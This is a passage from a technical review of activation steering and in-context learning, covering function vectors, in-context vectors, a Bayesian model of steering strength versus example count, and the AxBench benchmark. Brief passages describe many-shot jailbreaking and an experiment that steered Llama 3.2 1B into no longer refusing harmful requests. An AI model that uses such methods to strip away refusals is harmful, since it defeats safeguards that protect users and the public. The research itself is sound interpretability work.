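In another experiment, the researchers left the examples in place and injected the vector for a conflicting task. Given examples of choosing the last item of a list, the model chose the last item 95% of the time without an injected vector. When they injected the vector for "first item", it chose the first item 78% of the time, so the vector mostly overrode the examples.

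They also multiplied the task vectors by the model's output vectors to see which words each task vector favoured. In LLaMA 13B, the top words for the capitals task included "Paris", "capital" and "cities". In Pythia 12B, the top results were mostly single letters, so a vector can work without being readable in this way.

### Summing the outputs of a few heads

Function vectors come from smaller parts of the model. The attention in each layer consists of several heads, which compute their own attention weights in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 heads in total. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the task from the examples to the last token. For antonyms, the procedure is:

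1. Run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct antonym pairs each, and average every head's output at the last token.
2. Write prompts in the same format with shuffled answers, such as "hot → down, up → night", so that the pairs no longer follow a rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
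4. Do this for every head, average the rises over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest averages.
5. Add up the outputs from step 1 for the heads that remain. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
6. Add it to the activation at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, the causal effect of head j and the function vector for task t are

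effect(j) = p(right answer with head j replaced) − p(right answer)

v_t = Σ ā_j(t)

where ā_j(t) is the average output of head j on correct prompts for task t, and the sum runs over the chosen heads. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J and 100 in the largest Llama 2. Because step 4 averages over many tasks, the same heads serve for capitals as for antonyms, and only their outputs differ.

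The next table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including the two used as running examples. It covers only queries the model answered correctly with ten proper examples, so few-shot prompting would score 100% by construction.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | Vector only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
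| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector did much better alongside shuffled examples than alone. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer to give and in what format, so the vector has less to supply. In GPT-J, the vector alone reached 83.2% accuracy on capitals, 48.2% on antonyms and 19.7% on past tenses. It had little effect on some other tasks, including synonyms, the sentiment of film reviews and matching athletes to their sports.

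Selecting heads made a large difference. When the researchers instead added the whole average activation from the example prompts at the same depth, GPT-J's score without examples rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector added, GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens of the prompt 'The word "x", means' in 55.2% of cases, up from 1.5% without it. It still produced the antonym in 52.7% of cases when the sentence called for a synonym. In these tests the researchers added the vector at the end of the prompt and at every generated token.

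Simple word arithmetic could not turn words into their antonyms. If adding v to the embedding of "big" gave "small", and adding v to "small" gave "big", then adding v twice would lead back to the start, so 2v, and therefore v, would be zero. Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector triggers a nonlinear computation in later layers. As evidence, its effect drops to almost nothing when they add it near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

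They had some success with arithmetic on the tasks themselves. To name the capital of the last country in a list, they combined three function vectors:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

GPT-J reached 60% accuracy with this sum, 15% with a function vector extracted for the combined task, and 32% with ten examples. For the antonym of the last word, the accuracies were 7%, 2% and 25%, in the same order. These figures cover all queries, including those the model got wrong with examples. Across eight combined tasks, the sum did better than ten examples on three, and the directly extracted vector did worse than ten examples on seven.

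### The main direction of paired differences

Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors in 2023 for changes of style and behaviour, such as rewriting toxic sentences politely. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and compares it with function vectors. Like contrastive activation addition, the method starts from the differences between activations on paired texts, here an undesired one (the toxic sentence) and a desired one (its polite version). It finds the main direction of these differences at each layer, rather than their average, and adds a multiple of that direction at every layer and token position.

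The main direction comes from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *EasySteer* (2025), which presents a software framework for steering, gives the formula as

v = PCA({h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)})

where h(x⁺) and h(x⁻) are the activations on the desired and undesired text. The analysis cannot distinguish v from −v. The software therefore projects both sets of activations onto v and reverses its sign if the undesired texts score higher on average.

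For word tasks, Brumley and colleagues had to invent an undesired text. They paired each question and its right answer with the same question followed by one to five random words. For antonyms, the desired text would be "hot" followed by "cold", and the undesired text would be "hot" followed by random words.

### Opposite strengths

Brumley and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 2 Chat 7B. The paper reports seven tasks but names only six. Four are functional tasks, which require a precise output: giving antonyms, giving synonyms, naming the capitals of countries and capitalising a word. The two behavioural tasks are removing toxicity and turning negative reviews into positive text.

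The researchers built function vectors from 20 heads and added them at layer 11 of 32. For in-context vectors, they tried several strengths and numbers of pairs and kept the best combination for each task. They didn't tune function vectors this way, because changing the strength had produced incoherent text in their trials. The comparison therefore somewhat favours in-context vectors.

Function vectors nevertheless scored higher on all four functional tasks, and in-context vectors scored higher on both behavioural ones. The paper gives exact figures for capitalisation, scored by accuracy, and for the two behavioural tasks, scored by the share of outputs that a classifier judged safe or positive.

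| Task | Measure | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Score | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Capitalisation | Entropy | 3.23 | 3.26 | 3.21 |
| Removing toxicity | Score | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Removing toxicity | Entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Negative to positive | Score | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Negative to positive | Entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

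The toxicity figures come from the base version of Llama 2 7B. Entropy measures the variety of word sequences in the output, and it falls when the text becomes repetitive. On both behavioural tasks, the function vector made the desired behaviour less common than it was without any vector, though the toxicity result varied widely between runs.

In-context vectors scored high but made the output less fluent. Given a complaint about a car rental, the steered Llama 2 Chat wrote of "great deals, friendly and knowledgeable staff". Given a toxic sentence, a steered Pythia model produced little more than repeated fragments about "the law", which a safety classifier may well accept. The evaluation excluded outputs with an entropy below 2, so the success rates for in-context vectors cover only the remaining outputs.

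The format of the pairs strongly affected the results. With the plain pairs that Liu and colleagues had used, the in-context vector left capitalisation unchanged at 25.9%. Pairs in a question-and-answer format raised it to 66.5%. On behavioural tasks, the question-and-answer format produced the figures in the table but damaged the text even at low strengths. The plain pairs gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering, and the researchers used them for their main behavioural results.

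Both kinds of vector lost accuracy when the functional queries were put into ordinary sentences. Function vectors still gave much higher accuracy than the unsteered model on every task, while in-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks and lost nearly all of it on others.

Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither method can currently replace in-context learning in general, because each performed poorly on a group of tasks that the other handled better. Their baseline was the model without examples, so they did not directly compare either method with few-shot prompting.

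### Few heads or many

To explain why function vectors do poorly on behavioural tasks, Brumley and colleagues added up the causal effects of the 20 most influential heads for each task. The total was high for capitals and low for removing toxicity, and it correlated strongly with how well function vectors performed. They infer that some tasks depend on a few identifiable heads and others do not, which matters because a function vector can only carry the information its heads transport.

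This is plausible, but six tasks is a small sample for a correlation. The measure may also suit some tasks better than others, because it records the probability of a right answer. The only right answer for France is "Paris", but a toxic sentence has many acceptable rewrites that begin with different words, so a low total could mean that the measure misses the relevant heads.

Adding the function vector in the middle of the network instead of at layer 11 improved average performance on the behavioural tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. The same changes reduced accuracy on the functional tasks. So function vectors contain some information about behaviour, which the standard procedure doesn't fully use.

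Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the idea of a few crucial heads on far more models. They applied function vectors and task vectors to up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 11 tasks that included antonyms, capitals and translation. For each model and task, they compared the vector's best accuracy with the model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

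| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers took the best result over all layers. They also tuned the number of heads and the strength. Unlike Brumley and colleagues, they found that changing the strength of function vectors recovered performance in many models.

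The number of heads needed varied widely with both the task and the model. Translation into English worked best with relatively few heads, while translation from English improved with 64 or 128. Capitals had been the clearest case of a task with a few strong heads in Llama 2 Chat, but in one version of Mistral 7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model.

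A small set of attention heads can also be enough outside text. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that accuracy on relations between objects in images was highest with 6 to 12 heads and fell when more were added, because the less relevant heads added noise.

The chosen heads may also encode the prompt's format along with the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function vectors for the same concepts across different question formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format instead of concept, and those within a format pointed in nearly the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.90). Heads chosen for the consistency of their activations across formats gave vectors that reflected the concept more and the format less. The format information in function vectors may be one reason they lose accuracy when the prompt's format changes.

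### When the vector forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied where in a prompt a usable task vector appears. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and repeated the main tests on Qwen3. Every example in their prompts had a line starting with "Q:" and a line starting with "A:", so the same formatting tokens recurred throughout. They copied the activation at each of these tokens to the matching token in a prompt without examples, then checked whether the model could do the task.

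For most tasks, transplanting activations worked only when they came from the colon directly before the answer. Activations from the other formatting tokens gave an accuracy close to zero. Yet once the model had read one full example, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. This is another case in which a probe detects information that does not produce the behaviour when transplanted. Li and colleagues conclude that the model assembles a usable form of the task just before answering.

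On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors made from more examples were more accurate, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with that of few-shot prompting. In the Gemma models, vectors from different prompts for the same task also became more alike as the number of examples grew. Some Qwen3 models showed the opposite trend.

Task vectors do not require a large model or training on language. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes small transformers trained from scratch to infer a linear rule from number pairs. When a vector taken from such a model replaced the examples, the average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The paper reports no sign of a task vector with a different prompt format.

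A vector's effect also depends on the parts of the model that use it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines how a model continues abstract patterns such as A-B-A. When the prompt had no examples, one fixed vector could roughly replace an intermediate stage of the computation, but only if a later stage was available to read it. The paper argues that examples mainly amplify a signal in a circuit that already exists in the weights.

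### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Two of the 14 simple tasks that Li and colleagues tested involved counting, such as counting the colours in a list of three words. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models became much better at counting, but vectors from those prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, and that a single activation may not hold all the information needed.

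Longer answers caused a similar problem. When the model had to apply different rules to successive words, such as finding an antonym first and doing something else next, the vector usually produced only the first answer. Vectors for the later parts formed at the commas between answers, but inserting those alone didn't restore the whole task. A single vector did support the full output on some tasks that applied one rule throughout a list. Li and colleagues advise intervening again at the boundaries between subtasks when steering a model through several of them.

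Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of what a single vector can't do. They conjecture that a task vector works like one worked example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers without the softmax step in attention. Such a model predicts the output for a query z as Wz, where W is, up to scaling,

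W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + …

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, and each term maps z to yᵢ multiplied by the dot product xᵢ · z. If a task vector is equivalent to one example, W has only one term, so every prediction lies along the same line, whatever the query.

Some tasks work in both directions, such as changing the case of a letter. For these, the same W must turn x into y and y into x. Because all outputs lie on one line, y must be a multiple of x, say y = cx. Applying W to y then gives cWx = c²x, which must equal x, so c is 1 or −1. A single vector can therefore handle copying (c = 1) and exact negation (c = −1), but no other two-way rule.

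The researchers tested this prediction on Llama 7B with vectors from prompts of ten examples. The one-way scores below are for the direction shown.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
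| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English to French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The clearest result came from changing case, where examples gave perfect accuracy in both directions. With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter, but its case was almost random. The evidence from French is weaker because the examples did poorly too. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, as the theory predicts. The vector scored 0.98 on copying and 0.73 on antonyms, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 for examples.

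Antonyms fit the theory if the model represents a word and its opposite roughly as x and −x. Changing the sign then turns each word into the other, which no fixed offset can do, so this is compatible with the earlier argument against word arithmetic. However, real models are not linear, and the experiment did not test whether they represent antonyms this way.

Examples also may not mix additively. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) isolates each example's contribution to a function vector by blocking attention between examples. It notes that the contributions need not be additive, because removing one example can change the attention weights on all the others.

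Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment on Llama 13B that lets us estimate how many real examples a task vector can replace. They again extracted the vectors from prompts with ten examples.

| Task category | No examples | Task vector only | One example | Two examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 6.9% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| Letters and lists | 15.6% | 86.2% | 73.7% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
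| Translation | 7.0% | 73.5% | 57.8% | 75.7% | 83.3% |
| Grammar | 12.4% | 85.2% | 56.2% | 76.8% | 88.9% |
| Two-way tasks | 8.3% | 50.7% | 44.8% | 56.5% | 67.2% |

The vector roughly matched one real example on factual knowledge and beat one in the other four categories, as a mixture of ten examples plausibly would. It beat two real examples only on grammar and, narrowly, on letters and lists. Four real examples beat the vector in all five categories, by the most on two-way tasks.

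## One equation for steering and many-example prompts

Task vectors and similar vectors replace worked examples. A developer can also combine the two methods by steering a model whose prompt already contains many examples. Bigelow and colleagues, whose work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposed an equation that predicts the result from the number of examples and the steering strength. In this equation, each example counts as evidence for a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and steering changes the concept's starting probability, before any examples are counted.

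### Examples as evidence

Suppose a model's answers can reflect either a target concept c or its opposite c′, and let x be the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the odds of c after the examples:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which compare the two concepts before any examples. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better c accounts for the examples than c′ does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

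log-odds of c = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back into a probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 to 0.88 and log-odds of −6 to about 0.002. Bigelow and colleagues use the term "belief in c" for this probability, which they measure as the probability that the model gives an answer that fits c.

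In their experiments, every example in the prompt fits c and contradicts c′. An ideal observer would give each example the same weight, and the log Bayes factor would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies of language models found diminishing returns that follow a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount the evidence, which amounts to letting the nth example contribute A·n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The first N contributions add up to approximately

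∫₀ᴺ A·n^(−α) dn = [A/(1 − α)]·N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

The exponent α is unrelated to the steering strength, which is m in this section. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so the first example adds as much as the next three together. This discount for later examples is based on observations of how language models behave, not on Bayes' rule, and the researchers estimate α from their data.

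### Steering as a constant shift

The steering term assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept c has a direction d, and adding m·d to an activation raises the concept's intensity by m. This raises the log-odds that a linear classifier along d assigns to c by m‖d‖², whatever the prompt contains. A real steering vector, here a difference in means, only approximates d, so the researchers replace ‖d‖² with a parameter a that they fit to the data.

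The full equation is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering. Because a·m does not depend on the examples, it can be merged with b, and this is the sense in which steering changes the prior. The probability of an answer that fits the concept is σ(log-odds). One equation in the paper has the opposite signs inside the sigmoid, which would make the concept less probable with every example, but the rest of the derivation requires the signs used here.

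The model is equally likely to follow c or c′ when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In an invented case with b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, the log-odds are 2m − 6 + √N. The crossover comes at 36 examples without steering, 16 with m = 1, and 64 with m = −1.

| Examples | Probability at m = −1 | Probability at m = 0 | Probability at m = 1 |
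|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

One unit of steering strength always adds 2 to the log-odds, but the number of examples it saves varies. Raising m from −1 to 0 saves 28 examples, from 0 to 1 saves 20, and from 1 to 2 saves 12. The effect on the probability varies even more. Raising m from 0 to 1 adds less than 0.02 when the prompt is empty and 0.38 when it contains 36 examples.

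Bigelow and colleagues describe this pattern as two phases with a boundary between them, and warn that a small change in either control can alter behaviour dramatically near the boundary. They connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of harmful examples overcomes a model's safety training. The probability of the behaviour changes fastest at the boundary because the sigmoid is steepest there, but the log-odds do not change suddenly.

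### Five personas and 725 averages

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five personas that it rarely adopts by itself: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the rest. Each example in a prompt was one of these questions followed by the answer that fitted the persona.

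The researchers added each persona's vector at layer 12, which had worked best in a smaller trial. They tested every combination of 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. For each combination, they sampled 100 random sequences of examples, each with a randomly chosen final question, and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona.

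They then fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona. Each fit used 725 averages from the 29 strengths left after dropping ±5 and ±10. To test the equation, they held out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted it to the others and compared its predictions with the held-out results.

| Model and task | Correlation for behaviour | Correlation for crossover points |
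|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits it readily claims | 0.87 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, permuted sentiment labels | 0.96 | not given |

The largest model took on the personas after only a few examples. The traits that Llama's answers readily express include interests in science and music. In the sentiment task, the examples were sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped, so the model had to ignore the labels' usual meanings. The steering vector was the difference between activations with swapped labels and activations with normal labels. The model needed many more examples for this task than for the personas, but the equation still described the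 results well.

Four parameters are few for 725 averages, and the crossover predictions could easily have failed. But the test was easy in other ways. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and every prompt length appeared in the fitted data. The researchers did not check whether parameters from short prompts predict behaviour on long ones, or whether those from one persona apply to another. A high correlation for behaviour was also easy to get, because many of the averages are close to 1 and any S-shaped surface with its boundary in the right place would score well. They also didn't fit a rival equation, such as one in which examples change the effect of each unit of steering. The results show that adding the two effects is a good approximation, but they don't rule out a moderate interaction.

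Fitting to averages also hides what happens in individual prompts. If the model switched abruptly from one answer to the other at a different point in each sequence of examples, say after 10 examples in one and 40 in another, the average over many sequences would still rise smoothly. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the equation fits averages better than the raw data, and they compare this to findings that groups of people can behave optimally when individuals do not. A developer can therefore use the equation to estimate how many examples a persona needs to take hold, but not to predict whether a particular prompt will be enough.

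### Where the shift stops being constant

The predicted S-shaped response to steering held for strengths between −3 and 3 on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two personas. At larger strengths the probability drifted towards 0.5, even after long prompts, whereas the equation predicts it should approach 0 or 1. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the vector pushes the activation out of the region where belief is represented linearly. The average would also be 0.5 if the model simply gave the same answer to every question, since "Yes" was right for the persona on half of them.

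On another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that the model may represent the concept nonlinearly, that their method may have produced a poor vector, or that the model may lack the concept. Setting a to zero makes the equation fit this case, but the equation cannot predict which models will respond to steering or explain why it worked in only one or a few layers of those that did.

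A further experiment produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from questions that followed up to 128 examples of the persona. These vectors were longer than those computed from a single question, but they had a weaker effect after the researchers scaled all the vectors to equal length. Their direction also changed abruptly when the first example was added. If examples and steering move the activation in the same direction, one might expect vectors computed after examples to work at least as well as the others. The researchers call the finding counter-intuitive and don't explain it.

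### More than two outcomes

The equation describes a choice between c and c′, and the experiments mostly used "Yes" or "No" answers. In free text, a model chooses among thousands of possible next tokens. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes this case in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. It assumes that each concept corresponds to its own set of tokens and that the steering vector is a difference in means.

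Under these assumptions, the total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, as in the two-outcome case. Most individual tokens behave differently. Their probability rises, peaks and then falls, because other tokens gain more from each unit of strength. Consider three words with logits of 2m − 4, m − 1 and 0, where the first two belong to the target concept:

| Strength m | First target word | Second target word | Target concept in total |
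|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Strong steering makes the model almost certain to express the concept, but by then one word has taken nearly all the probability from the other. This may be one reason large vectors produce repetitive text. The strength at which a token is most likely also depends on the context, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to the prompt. They report that experiments on eleven language models support their predictions. None of these effects can appear in a test with only two allowed answers, so a simple equation is more likely to fit its results.

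Related concepts raise another difficulty, because the derivation assumes that their directions barely overlap. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate them for six emotions, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These side effects were fairly predictable, since the positions of two emotions on a two-dimensional map derived from the model's ratings correlated with how much steering for one affected the other (r = 0.65).

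The original experiments depended on uniform examples. Each persona example carried about the same kind of evidence, so N was a reasonable measure of how much the model had seen. In a story, one sentence may change nothing, while the next reveals that the hero has died. The researchers say this variation makes it hard to model the learning curve directly on free text, so they study the path of the ratings instead.

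### Additive effects and separate mechanisms

An equation that adds two effects describes a model's outputs. If examples raise the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 3 and a vector raises it by 2, the total is 5, even if the two work through different layers and directions. The fit therefore supports the claim that steering and examples trade off predictably, but it is much weaker evidence for the "common Bayesian mechanism" that Bigelow and colleagues say they have revealed. Three papers from 2026 bear on that stronger claim.

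In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object that steering puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. Their proof relies on prompts being countable. Each prompt produces one activation at a given position and layer, so all possible prompts produce only countably many points in a continuous space. Under mild assumptions about how the model was initialised and trained, a difference-in-means vector has zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto one of these points. The researchers conclude that examples and steering are not mechanistically equivalent, and they name the belief-updating account as one they are arguing against.

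Exact equality is too strict a test to decide the matter. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so by this test even adding a comma to a prompt would count as a new mechanism. To match the behaviour, a prompt only needs to produce activations close enough to the steered ones, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Akar's German suffixes, described earlier, show that an approximate match can reproduce most of a vector's effect.

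Their experiment with examples is more informative. They steered Llama 3.2 1B so that it stopped refusing harmful requests, then tried to get the same behaviour with up to 64 examples of compliance. At 32 and 64 examples the model refused less often, yet its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This suggests that the two methods produce similar behaviour through different changes to the activations. However, the distance measures every difference between the activations, including whatever the model stores about dozens of earlier exchanges. The examples could have moved the activations closer to the steered ones along the refusal direction but further away along many others.

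Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared a vector with the full effect of a prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of words generated by random walks on a hidden map, either a four-by-four grid or a ring of 16 words. The model had to continue with a word next to the current one on the map. It could infer the map or use induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that came after it.

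They fitted a version of the same equation in which b depends on the number of bits needed to describe the map, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The grid had the lower prior, which they took as a sign that the model infers structure and penalises complexity. But they compared only two maps, so any other difference between a grid and a ring could explain the result equally well.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues then computed the difference between the mean activations for grid and ring prompts and added it to the last activation of new ring prompts. This moved the model's predictions 45% of the way from ring to grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A single shared direction thus accounted for less than half of the prompt's effect. Replacing the whole activation in a late layer moved the predictions nearly all the way, as expected so close to the output. They conclude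 that local copying and inference about the map operate in parallel.

### Priors that evidence should wash out

The most direct test of the additive term is the coin-toss experiment in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026). Li, Wu and colleagues showed models a record of tosses and measured the probability the models assigned to heads on the next one. Their steering vector was the difference in mean activations between records with 75% heads and records with 25%. They applied it at every position, as in the persona experiments, and added more tosses to the prompt.

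The additive equation described only one of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, the vector shifted the log-odds by a constant amount regardless of how many new tosses followed, as the equation predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew with the number of tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the current prediction, but it shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3 after new tosses and made the model much less responsive to them.

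Even the result for Llama fits poorly with the idea of a changed prior. A changed prior is the same as a constant shift in the log-odds when there are only two hypotheses, but not when the hypotheses are the possible biases of a coin. An ideal observer who starts with no preference between biases and has seen k heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a changed prior works like adding four imaginary heads. With no real tosses, the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.83. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it is only 0.52, because the evidence outweighs the prior. A constant shift of the same initial size would keep it at 0.83. In this task, Llama's vector acted more like a constant shift in the answer than a changed belief about the coin.

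Li and colleagues also added the vector only once, at the last few positions of a record of 16 tosses, and then let the model read 16 new ones. The equation does not cover this case. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the single addition changed the prediction at least as much as a real record with more heads would have, or nearly so. After the new tosses, at most 12% of that change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for the real records. Replacing the new tosses with a passage about a library did not remove the change, so the new evidence overrode it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change from adding the vector at 16 positions lasted slightly better than the change from a real record. Most layers of this model carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, but the researchers caution that they cannot conclude from one such model that this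 design is the reason.

They then tried to steer how firmly the model held its prediction. They measured this by how many new tosses the old record counted for when the two conflicted. In Llama, a record of 64 tosses counted for as much as about 17 new ones, and a record of 8 for about 5. Adding the difference in mean activations between long and short records to a short one left it at 3 to 5. In Qwen3.8-27B, the same procedure left a short record at 2 to 3, compared with 21 for a long one. A vector could reproduce the prediction that evidence would have produced, but not the greater resistance to new evidence that comes from having seen more.

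The number of examples was also an unstable measure of evidence. An ideal observer would give 64 tosses the same weight whether the prompt lists them or states only the totals. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, Li and colleagues found that the list counted as 20 to 53 tosses and the totals as 9 to 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Values of γ and α that fit one prompt format therefore may not hold for another.

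## Steering against prompting on 500 concepts: AxBench

Most of the comparisons so far tested vectors against prompts on a handful of behaviours, often with prompts that nobody had tried hard to improve. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was the first large direct comparison. It tested prompting, fine-tuning and a range of steering methods on the same concepts with the same scoring, and prompting performed best. The paper appeared at ICML 2025, and other researchers have since used the benchmark to test methods meant to close the gap with prompting.

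### Concepts, prompts and a judge

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia publishes a short description of what each learned direction seems to respond to, such as "terms related to apple trees". Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers, which were layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model.

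For each concept, AxBench used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 144 training examples. Half were answers that included the concept, and half were ordinary answers. The two halves used different instructions, unlike the contrast pairs for Llama 2 Chat, which differed by only one token.

The steered model then had to answer ten everyday instructions while bringing in the concept. The researchers used five of the answers to choose the best steering strength for that concept and scored the other five. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt from the concept's description, and the researchers placed it before the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reused this procedure in *Steering LLMs?* and give the example of a prompt telling the model that it "must always incorporate the concept of baseball into your responses".

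GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge. It rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean of the three,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
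| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

If the concept is apple trees and the instruction asks for help with sorting a list, a fluent essay about apple trees scores 0, and so does a perfect answer about sorting that never mentions them. A vector can therefore score above 0 only if some steering strength is high enough to bring in the concept and low enough to keep the answer on topic. Turner and colleagues used an easier test for the GPT-2 XL wedding vector, counting only how often the text mentioned weddings.

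### Six ways to find a direction

The methods differ mainly in how they turn examples into a vector v. Let h⁺ be the activations on answers with the concept and h⁻ the activations on answers without it.

The **difference in means** is the simplest:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The **principal component** is the direction of unit length along which the positive activations vary most. It maximises

Σ (v · (h⁺ − mean(h⁺)))²

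This calculation does not use the negative examples. If every positive answer mentions apple trees but some are recipes and others are poems, the main axis of variation may separate recipes from poems. The in-context vectors described earlier avoid part of this problem because they are computed from differences between paired texts.

A **probe** learns to classify activations as positive (y = 1) or negative (y = 0), and its weights serve as the vector. Training minimises

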